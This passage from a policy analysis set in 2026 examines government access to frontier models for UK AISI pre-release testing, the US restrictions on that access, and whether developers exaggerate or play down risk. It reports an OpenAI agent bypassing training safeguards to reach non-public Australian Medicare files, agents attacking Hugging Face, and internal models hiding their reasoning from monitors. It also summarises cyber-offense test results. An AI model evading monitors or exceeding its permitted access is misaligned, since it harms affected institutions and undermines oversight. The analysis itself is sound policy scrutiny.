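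RUSI argues that Washington has turned access to frontier AI into a national security question that a few people decide by criteria outsiders can't see. It adds that a company negotiating alone with the US government is in a weak position, especially after the Pentagon has called it a supply chain risk. RUSI's claim that the new arrangements leave out every country except the United States was overstated at the time, since UK AISI had tested both models before the ban, but it looked stronger in September.

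### The interruption in September

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September and did not give it to UK AISI. According to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, this was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release evaluation of an Anthropic model. OpenAI let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before releasing it the same week.

Kelly quotes a letter from Henry de Zoete, the institute's director, to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. De Zoete wrote that, by Anthropic's account, "no organisations outside of the US had access to the model". That can't fully explain the lack of UK pre-release testing. Ticong points out in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had also limited Mythos 5 to selected US organisations after a government review, and UK AISI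 had still tested it.

Some British officials suspected that the White House had asked Anthropic to withhold the model, according to a Financial Times report relayed in Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*. The officials had no confirmation, and Anthropic declined to comment.

On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British testers until the US had reviewed them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report the next day (Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). This makes the officials' suspicion about Mythos 5.1 more plausible, but doesn't prove it.

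The two companies had released Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna two days before the report. British testers could presumably try the public versions, but those have their safeguards on, and it was too late to find problems before release.

The White House reversed its request after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026). The next day Narayan confirmed that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He didn't name the others, so it isn't clear whether they included Mythos 5.1. He also warned that anyone relying on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express).

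| Model | UK AISI's access in 2026 | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Tested by mid-April | British ministers and UK AISI |
| Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Tested before release in June | A minister, in the House of Lords |
| Mythos 5.1 | None at release in September | UK AISI's director |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested before release in September | UK AISI's director |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Under test by 12 October | The AI minister |
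| GPT-6.2 Astra | Tested before release in November | OpenAI |

The last test used a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which UK AISI had built with strong security and without deliberately leaving a way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, and the National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the result doesn't prove a model could evade a capable security team.

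The institute had expected to use the cyber test for months. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 5 hours and 18 minutes, using about $50 of computing, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The prime minister saw the findings before they became public. Without access, he would have had to rely on what OpenAI or the US government told him.

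Parliament has less direct access to the evidence than the government does. In January, when asked which developers had given the institute early access, Narayan replied that the government doesn't give a "running commentary" on testing (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In September, Byrne complained in *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026) that the institute had taken almost two months to answer his committee's request to meet, and had then proposed a date in a parliamentary recess.

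### What other governments got

Other governments had less access than Britain. The Lords minister described UK AISI as one of "only a handful of organisations" with access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 before release, so most governments can't have had it. The June directive then applied to all foreigners. If de Zoete's account is right, no agency in the EU, Japan, India or Canada had Mythos 5.1 when it launched.

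The European Union got some concessions for its companies. On 2 June Anthropic announced wider access to Mythos, which RUSI interprets partly as an attempt to make amends with European organisations. Ten days later, the directive cut off access to the newer models. According to Minval Politika, the European Commission responded that security was a shared problem and that the measures should not discriminate against partners. European leaders met Trump and Anthropic's Dario Amodei at the G7 summit that month, but RUSI says they didn't discuss the directive and the meeting settled nothing.

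European officials may also have learned little about Mythos from the European companies that gained access to it. A bank that uses a model to find flaws in its own software may have no reason to measure what else the model can do, or no permission to share what it finds.

### The American case for going first

A senior US official told Politico that the government made the September request because it wanted to make sure US systems were secure before companies shared the models with partners. If a model can find unknown flaws in American networks, each additional group with access is another possible source of a leak, and the US can't discipline foreign staff who are careless. According to Butcher, Geoffrey Irving, formerly UK AISI's chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies lacked the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models. American officials might reasonably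 want to add as little as possible to that risk.

The official also said that US review had been the policy for "every new frontier model". That could be consistent with UK AISI's earlier tests, because the US could have reviewed those models first and left UK AISI time to test them before release. A short delay would have done Britain little harm, but the September request was more damaging because it had no public end date and companies released models while it was in force.

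A longer wait also harms the United States. UK AISI is much larger than the American testing centre, and finding a flaw before release protects American users. Allied banks and software suppliers also connect to American networks. If UK AISI first got Mythos 5.1 on 12 October, it had lost 41 days, most of the eight weeks that British officials might need to check a model and help operators prepare.

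Washington could also use access as a bargaining tool in unrelated disputes, as Martin warned. The public evidence doesn't show that this happened in September. But the security argument is much stronger for a fixed review period, perhaps two weeks for the US and then two for close allies, than for an open-ended request.

### The Australian Medicare breach

A government may also need to know when a foreign company's model has broken into the government's systems. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent got into a health data portal run by the Australian government and accessed non-public files. The model had bypassed safeguards during training, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

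- On 18 June the agent reached non-public files on the Medicare portal.
- In August OpenAI learned what had happened.
- On 10 September the Australian government was told, 84 days after the breach.
- On 23 September Australian officials disclosed the breach to the public, as CNA reported.

Two failures account for the 84 days. OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to find out, depending on which day in August it did, and the government then heard nothing for another 10 to 40 days. Better monitoring of agents would have shortened the first delay, and a duty to notify would have shortened the second.

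If California's 15-day deadline had applied, the report might not have been due before Australia heard. If OpenAI found out on 1 August, the report would have been due on 16 August, 25 days before Australia heard. If it found out on 31 August, the report would have been due on 15 September, after Australia knew. Under a 72-hour deadline like New York's, the report would have been due between 7 and 37 days before Australia heard. But those laws send reports to state offices in the US, so Australia would still have depended on somebody passing the news on.

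The delay in detecting the breach may have mattered for others as well. The breach came 23 days before OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face. If OpenAI had noticed it promptly, it would at least have had a reason to check whether its other agents were doing similar things.

Laws that make victims report breaches wouldn't have helped much, since victims can only report breaches they notice. Britain plans to tighten these requirements for operators of critical infrastructure, according to Butcher. Trump's new AI task force said on 9 October that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*. It would also be useful to require developers to tell foreign victims directly, at the same time as they tell the US government.

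### Options for a government without a developer

A government with a large market can require developers to provide information as a condition of selling there. The EU does this through the AI Act. RUSI contrasts this published law with the American order, which has a classified threshold. A smaller country could copy the law, but a developer might sell elsewhere instead. The law would also have to cover models that the company hasn't put on the local market. A rule triggered by a release in Britain would have missed Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic offered only to US organisations.

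Legal powers can also make voluntary cooperation harder. RUSI reports that developers are reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator, whereas UK AISI can't fine a company for what it finds. This reluctance is the best argument against turning UK AISI into a licensing body. Parliament could instead require developers to give the institute access and leave any penalties to another agency. In August Narayan defended the voluntary system but declined to rule out a law on testing (eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026)).

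Technical skill has worked better than any other option so far. In October Britain promised UK AISI another £120 million. That is roughly twice the yearly budget implied by the American comparisons, though the money may cover more than one year. Few countries could match that, but a smaller one could specialise. Australia, for instance, might become very good at testing attacks on health systems. A government's skill gives a company a reason to share its model, but events in September showed that this reason may not outweigh a request from the company's own government.

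Britain also has a conflict of interest. *UK vows 100 mn euros for biosecurity lab* (Reid, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic will provide the country's new biosecurity lab, announced in the same package, with model credits worth up to twice what the government is investing in it. This will make it a little harder for the government to publish embarrassing test results about either company.

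Allies can share the work of testing models. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) describes an exercise that Singapore, Japan and Britain led, with Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and South Korea taking part. They tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages, which would have been hard for any one country to do alone. But sharing a testing method doesn't give governments access to unreleased models. If the others rely on Britain to test those models, they all lose that information when Britain loses access, and Britain's agreements with developers may prevent it from sharing the results.

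A ministry that buys AI services could require the supplier in its contract to report any contact between its models and government systems, including during training, within 72 hours of discovering it. Such a requirement would have been useful to Australia if any part of its government had such a contract with OpenAI. The contract could also require the supplier to challenge an order to cut off service. Microsoft has publicly promised to go to court if any government orders it to suspend its European cloud operations, according to RUSI. But a small government's contract is worth little to a frontier developer, and a threat to cancel it is unconvincing if public services depend on the model.

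The most expensive option is to build a domestic model. After the June ban, *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition* (Saran, 2026) argued that Britain can't rely on allies and should build its own full set of AI technology. Lord Tarassenko, an adviser to the Alan Turing Institute, told the Lords that the institute could lead a team to train a British model for "millions of pounds, not billions of dollars". The minister preferred to invest in things that other countries can't do without, such as new kinds of AI chip. The government has committed £1.6 billion to its plans for AI companies and hardware. At about $1 billion per frontier training run, the whole sum would pay for roughly two runs.

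A cheaper model could keep public services running during another ban, and the people who trained it would be better at questioning developers. But the government would learn very little from the model about what OpenAI or Anthropic will release next. Technical skill still looks like the best investment for finding that out, combined with a legal duty to notify foreign victims and an agreement with Washington that limits how long allies have to wait.

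## Judging whether developers have made officials too alarmed or too calm

Critics of governments' dependence on developers disagree about how it affects officials' judgement. Some think developers exaggerate AI's capabilities to win favourable rules, money or prestige. Others think developers play down bad news, so governments act too slowly.

### The claim that developers exaggerate

On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied to a post by Anthropic's Jack Clark by accusing the company of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture occurs when public authority serves the industry it oversees. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei,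 rejected the charge, and LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

The AI Now Institute, a research centre critical of large technology companies, also thinks that developers exaggerate, but it expects nearly the opposite result. In the institute's *Big Tech Enters the War Business*, its chief AI scientist Heidy Khlaaf calls the companies' talk of a civilisational struggle "simply a cover" for gaining power and funding. On this view, a company that seems vital to the nation escapes regulation. The institute's *The AGI Mythology* makes a similar argument about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work. It says that officials who expect AGI soon have "an excuse to sit on their hands" about the harm that existing systems do.

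Sacks thinks exaggeration produces too many rules, and AI Now thinks it produces too few. Both arguments would gain support from evidence that officials believed an exaggerated claim, so choosing between them would require looking at what the officials did next.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a narrower complaint about Mythos Preview, the hacking model that Anthropic withheld from the public in April 2026. The day after the announcement, he wrote in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement … was overblown*, "To a certain degree, I feel that we were played." He argued that Anthropic had tested the model with an important protection switched off, that freely downloadable models could already do a fair amount of the same work, and that Mythos was only incrementally better than its recent predecessors. He still thought the demonstration showed a need for better regulation.

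People can also accuse a company of capture for selfish reasons. *Reverse regulatory capture*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how industry groups can make the accusation to defeat a rule they dislike. Sacks was a technology investor before he joined the White House, and start-ups benefit if officials see a call for regulation as a trick by a large rival. He may still be right about Anthropic, but his claim needs the same checking as the company's.

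### The claim that officials are too calm

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. He posted on X that people who develop AI sincerely think it could wipe out humanity this decade. Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, added, "We really do earnestly believe A.I. could kill all humans!" CBS News reported that in July more than 1,000 employees of AI companies had asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately pace automated AI research.

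Employees at several frontier companies told Mills that their executives were out of touch with how severe the risks had become, and people with direct knowledge of the unreleased models feared that executives would put profit first. Her sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hid or misrepresented their reasoning to satisfy human monitors. If these accounts are right, officials who hear mostly from executives may get a calmer picture than engineers would give them. Anthropic replied that it might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

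The companies' general fears are public. Any official could read Coxon's post, and Amodei has called for slower development. Sincere fear also doesn't prove danger, since people who worry about AI are more likely to take jobs in AI safety. The claim is stronger when it concerns particular facts that a company knows and officials don't, such as a failed safeguard or a break-in. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (April 2026) complained that companies were becoming less transparent as their models became more powerful, and that federal law didn't require them to be transparent.

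### What would count as evidence

Both claims can be tested by comparing what a developer said with what somebody measured later:

- Inflation means that officials acted on a developer's claim that later measurement did not bear out.
- Deflation means that later measurement exceeded what officials had been told, or that bad news reached them late.

An exaggeration counts as inflation only if it affected policy, so one that officials ignored would not qualify. The developer need not have meant to mislead anyone, and an honest mistake would count if officials acted on it.

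To show that a company was insincere, a critic would need evidence that its staff believed something else at the time. The study of German banks described earlier had such evidence, because the banks charged higher interest on the loans whose risk they had understated. For an AI developer, the evidence might be an internal forecast that contradicted what its executives told a minister.

A test of whether officials are too alarmed or too calm should also measure what a model can do, since the harm it causes depends on how people respond. If officials warn hospitals about a new model, the hospitals fix their software, and no attack follows, the warning might look like a false alarm because it worked. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes sceptics who argued that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored close to Mythos on many tests, and that its release hadn't caused a cyber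 catastrophe. The absence of a catastrophe is some evidence against the worst predictions, but safeguards and faster repairs could also explain it.

### Testing Anthropic's warning about Mythos Preview

Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview was a leap forward in both finding and exploiting security flaws. The UK's AI Security Institute published its own tests soon after, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

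The strongest result came from The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos also solved 73% of a separate set of expert-level hacking challenges. No model could solve any of these before April 2025.

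The simulation was easier than a real attack. The model started with access to the network, nobody was defending it, and there was no penalty for setting off an alarm. UK AISI therefore concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended systems, but could not say whether it would succeed against well-defended ones. This finding justified telling ordinary businesses to improve their security, but it was much weaker support for the fear, which Marcus attributed to the columnist Thomas Friedman, that children might accidentally blow up the power grid.

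In May, the UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 and the earlier version of Mythos each finished it in 3 of 10.

The improvement from three successes to six could be luck. If the nine successes in twenty attempts were split at random between the two versions, the newer one would get six or more about 18% of the time. But the newer version also finished a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had finished it before, which makes a real improvement more likely.

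According to Epoch AI, this stronger version is the one Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. UK AISI's first results therefore understated the capabilities of the model that outside companies were already using. The difference between the versions also explains part of the argument about hype, because some people who found Mythos no better than GPT-5.5 were looking at the weaker version's scores.

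Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of which measure how well a model exploits a flaw, into one index. On that index, Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The index isn't fully independent because it includes some tests that Anthropic and OpenAI ran on their own models. But UK AISI's simulations support the same conclusion, and Marcus's "incrementally better" looks too dismissive.

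The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Among 21 large organisations, the number of serious flaws on record was 142% above its 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million of free use to organisations that searched their software with Mythos, so the extra searching may explain as much of the increase as the model's skill does. The start-up AISLE claims that even small downloadable models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, which supports Marcus's point about such models.

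Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it worked better than earlier tools. Curl is an unusually hard test because people had already checked it with several AI scanners, so this result doesn't show that Mythos was poor at finding flaws. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was very good at finding them, but that earlier models were too, and that the size of the improvement was unclear. Anthropic's claim of a leap in this skill was therefore stronger than the public evidence supported.

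Officials acted on the warning, as the British ministers' letter to businesses shows. The White House also asked Anthropic not to give more organisations access to Mythos, according to a Wall Street Journal story relayed in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Even this request is not clear evidence of alarm, because although the White House seemingly feared that the model would reach the wrong people, it also worried that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve new customers and the government at once.

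### Six cases compared

| Case | What the developer had said | What officials did | Later evidence | What the case can show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview exploiting flaws, April 2026 | It was a leap over earlier models | Britain warned businesses; the White House reportedly asked for limits on access | UK AISI's tests and Epoch AI's index supported the claim | A company's alarm can be justified |
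| Mythos Preview finding flaws, April 2026 | It was a leap here too | The same | Curl's maintainers saw no gain over earlier tools; the overall gain is unclear | A claim can be too strong without clearly changing a decision |
| The pace of research at Anthropic, 2026 | Doubling it would take about ten times the productivity gain that Mythos Preview had brought | No known action | METR estimated in November that the pace had roughly doubled in a year | A company may be too calm about its own progress |
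| Fable 5's safeguards, June 2026 | Anthropic released the model and disputed the government's concern about a jailbreak | The US government cut off access | The government restored access by July; no public test settled the dispute | Officials can be more alarmed than the developer |
| The Medicare breach, June to September 2026 | Nothing for 84 days | They could not respond to what they didn't know | OpenAI's agent had reached non-public files | Bad news can arrive late |
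| Secret encryption findings, late 2026 | The findings are not public | The NSA issued a warning | No public measurement | Nothing yet in either direction |

The Medicare breach is the clearest case of deflation. Australian officials were too calm because they didn't know there was anything to respond to. The case doesn't show that OpenAI hid the breach for 84 days, since the company itself only found out in August.

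The case of Anthropic's research pace is less certain, because METR's estimate is imprecise and extra computing power or staff could have caused some of the acceleration. If AI did cause most of it, Anthropic's estimate was much too cautious. The acceleration surprised METR's team too, so Anthropic was not necessarily insincere.

Anthropic's public message also looked too strong in places. In late April, Axios reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were claiming their best coding models were "now building themselves". By Anthropic's own index, Claude led only about a quarter of the company's AI research four months later. Anthropic may therefore have both exaggerated how much AI was doing and underestimated how soon research would speed up.

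None of the six cases is a clear example of inflation, but that is weak evidence that inflation is rare. Officials receive many claims in private, and an agency that acted on a false one might not want to announce it. Deflation can be even harder to detect, because an incident inside a company may never become public, whereas customers and researchers can eventually check an exaggerated claim about a released model. The public record therefore probably omits more bad news than false alarms.

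Officials can also be too calm even when no company has reassured them. In November 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, although AISI couldn't tell whether this marked a lasting change. AISI had based both estimates on its own tests, and it had more access to unreleased models than almost any other government body.

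### Where officials say their views came from

In a March 2025 conversation about AGI, Ben Buchanan, President Biden's former AI adviser, told the New York Times columnist Ezra Klein that the administration had been preparing for something "that was not going to arrive during our time in office" (*The Government Knows A.G.I. Is Coming*). Officials were planning for systems that nobody had yet built, so they must have relied on somebody's forecast, but Buchanan didn't say whose in that remark. In his reply, *Ezra Klein’s new take on AGI*, Marcus agreed that AGI would matter a great deal but thought Klein was too certain that it was close.

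Three days before he left office in January 2025, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, warned that the next few years would decide whether AI led to catastrophe and whether China or America would lead in it, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Axios added that Biden's senior officials brought up China in every background conversation. Some of their urgency therefore came from rivalry with China, but developers make the same argument, so it is hard to say who persuaded whom.

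Sullivan described his sources in more detail that August in a podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. He said he had "tried to cast a very wide net" and had met the leaders of all the frontier developers, technologists who doubted the companies' claims, investors and academics. Demonstrations of the models "definitely made an impression" on him. He had used such tools much less in office than afterwards, so he probably depended more on what other people showed him.

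He did not adopt the companies' most dramatic predictions. He told The Cognitive Revolution that powerful AI within a few years was a distinct possibility but not inevitable, because very capable people disagreed about it. He took existential danger seriously but preferred to work on more immediate problems, such as cyberattacks and job losses. After leaving office, he read AI 2027, a scenario in which AI begins to improve itself very quickly, and asked technologists whether it was right. Some, but not all, called it entirely credible.

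Industry was not giving officials a single message. At least one technology investor, Marc Andreessen, pushed Sullivan to see the benefits of AI. Sullivan told Axios that Andreessen had argued that a national security adviser should also want the world to run on American AI, and that he found this "a very fair point". Andreessen described his talks with the administration much more angrily, calling them "absolutely horrifying".

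These recollections are useful, but former officials have reasons to present their judgement as independent, and they may not know which conversation changed their minds. Sullivan listed many sources without saying how much weight he gave to each. He also spoke for the White House more than for Congress, where he thought most members still lacked a sense of urgency. He thought legislators respond more to events in the world than to demonstrations, so the companies may have less power to alarm them than Altman's 2023 dinner suggested.

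### What experts told Wei and colleagues

*How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, a 2024 study by Wei, Ezell and colleagues, is the best-known research on this kind of influence. They conducted 17 interviews in January and February of that year, each lasting 40 to 60 minutes. They spoke with one current and one former congressional staffer, five academics and researchers, six people at American think tanks and other civil society groups, and four policy experts in Europe. They did not approach anyone then working for a developer of general-purpose AI.

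They showed each interviewee a table of ways in which companies might influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. These came up most often:

- Agenda-setting, or steering officials towards some problems and away from others (15 of 17 interviews).
- Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners (13).
- Influence on academics, for example through research funding (10).
- Information management, or choosing what officials learn (9).
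- The prestige of technology executives and technical experts (7).
- Influence on the media (7).

Information management is closest to this subject. Interviewees complained that companies withheld facts about their models and training data, answered inquiries slowly, and publicised only flattering examples of how people used AI. The former congressional staffer said companies liked to argue about technical details because they knew more about them, just as the military likes to argue with critics about its own statistics.

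The interviews support AI Now's worry more than Sacks's. Most interviewees who discussed the content of policy feared weak rules or no rules. Only three talked about companies using regulation to hold back competitors, and two of them doubted it was happening. One interviewee reported that companies used an alarming message to argue against regulation, telling officials it would make the United States lose an arms race with China. Most interviewees did not think companies had captured US policy, and Wei and colleagues warn readers not to conclude that they had.

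The numbers show only how many interviewees thought a method was important, not how far it changed anyone's mind. Showing interviewees a list may also have prompted answers they would not have given unaided. The sample was small and not random, and few interviewees had experienced these methods as government staff. The study predates the state reporting laws, Mythos and the White House's testing framework.

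Newer studies have used other evidence. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026) analyses themes in the Senate's AI oversight hearings of 2023 and 2024. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) looks at how people bring evidence to regulators through public comments. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (2026), Birhane, Angius and colleagues map industry interference and argue that it threatens the rule of law. Hearings and comments are easier to study than private conversations because anyone can read them. But they leave out the briefings in which officials hear about unreleased models, and they can't show what an official believed beforehand.

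### Why the net effect is hard to measure

Suppose an official thinks there is a 20% chance that criminals will use AI to attack hospitals within a year. In the same week, a company gives her a private briefing and a government institute publishes its own tests. Her estimate rises to 50%. If the tests alone would have raised it to 45%, the briefing added 5 percentage points, but if the tests would have raised it only to 25%, the briefing added 25 points. Someone who knows only her two estimates can't tell which happened, and she may not know either.

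This is roughly what happened with Mythos. Within about a week, officials could read Anthropic's announcement, newspaper columns and the sceptics' replies, and British ministers also had UK AISI's results. Outsiders don't know exactly what Anthropic said in its briefing, so they can't separate the briefing's influence from that of the public evidence. The secrecy of later government reviews makes this harder. Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute said "we wouldn't know" if companies were building or testing potentially harmful capabilities.

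Officials also choose whom to hear. A minister who already worries about AI may invite people who share that worry, and one who wants faster growth may invite investors. So even if officials who met Anthropic were more alarmed than those who met Meta, the meetings might not be the cause. Counts of lobbyists don't establish an effect on officials' views either. Wei and colleagues cite a finding that industry had hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists working on AI in 2023. That shows whose arguments officials could hear most easily, but companies disagree with each other, so many industry meetings could leave an official more alarmed, calmer or confused.

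A government could learn more by asking officials to write down their estimates before a company briefing, straight after it, and after seeing independent tests. If some officials saw the tests first, it could compare the two groups. Few officials attend any one briefing, so the results would be rough, and participants might talk to each other. The records could stay confidential until the company's claims had been tested.

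Such a study would also have to record when each claim was made, because the companies' positions have changed. In 2023 Altman asked the Senate for a licensing agency. *Artificial Guarantees*, by the campaign group ControlAI, contrasts Amodei's warning that AI could cause large-scale destruction within one to three years with Anthropic's lobbying against the enforcement of safety standards in California. ControlAI treats such contrasts as hypocrisy, though a company can fear a technology and still object to a particular bill.

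About a year after that lobbying, Sacks blamed Anthropic for too much state regulation. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California for a stronger law. The government changed its position too. Eight months after its AI adviser accused Anthropic of spreading fear, the government cut off access to two of the company's models because it considered them a threat to national security.
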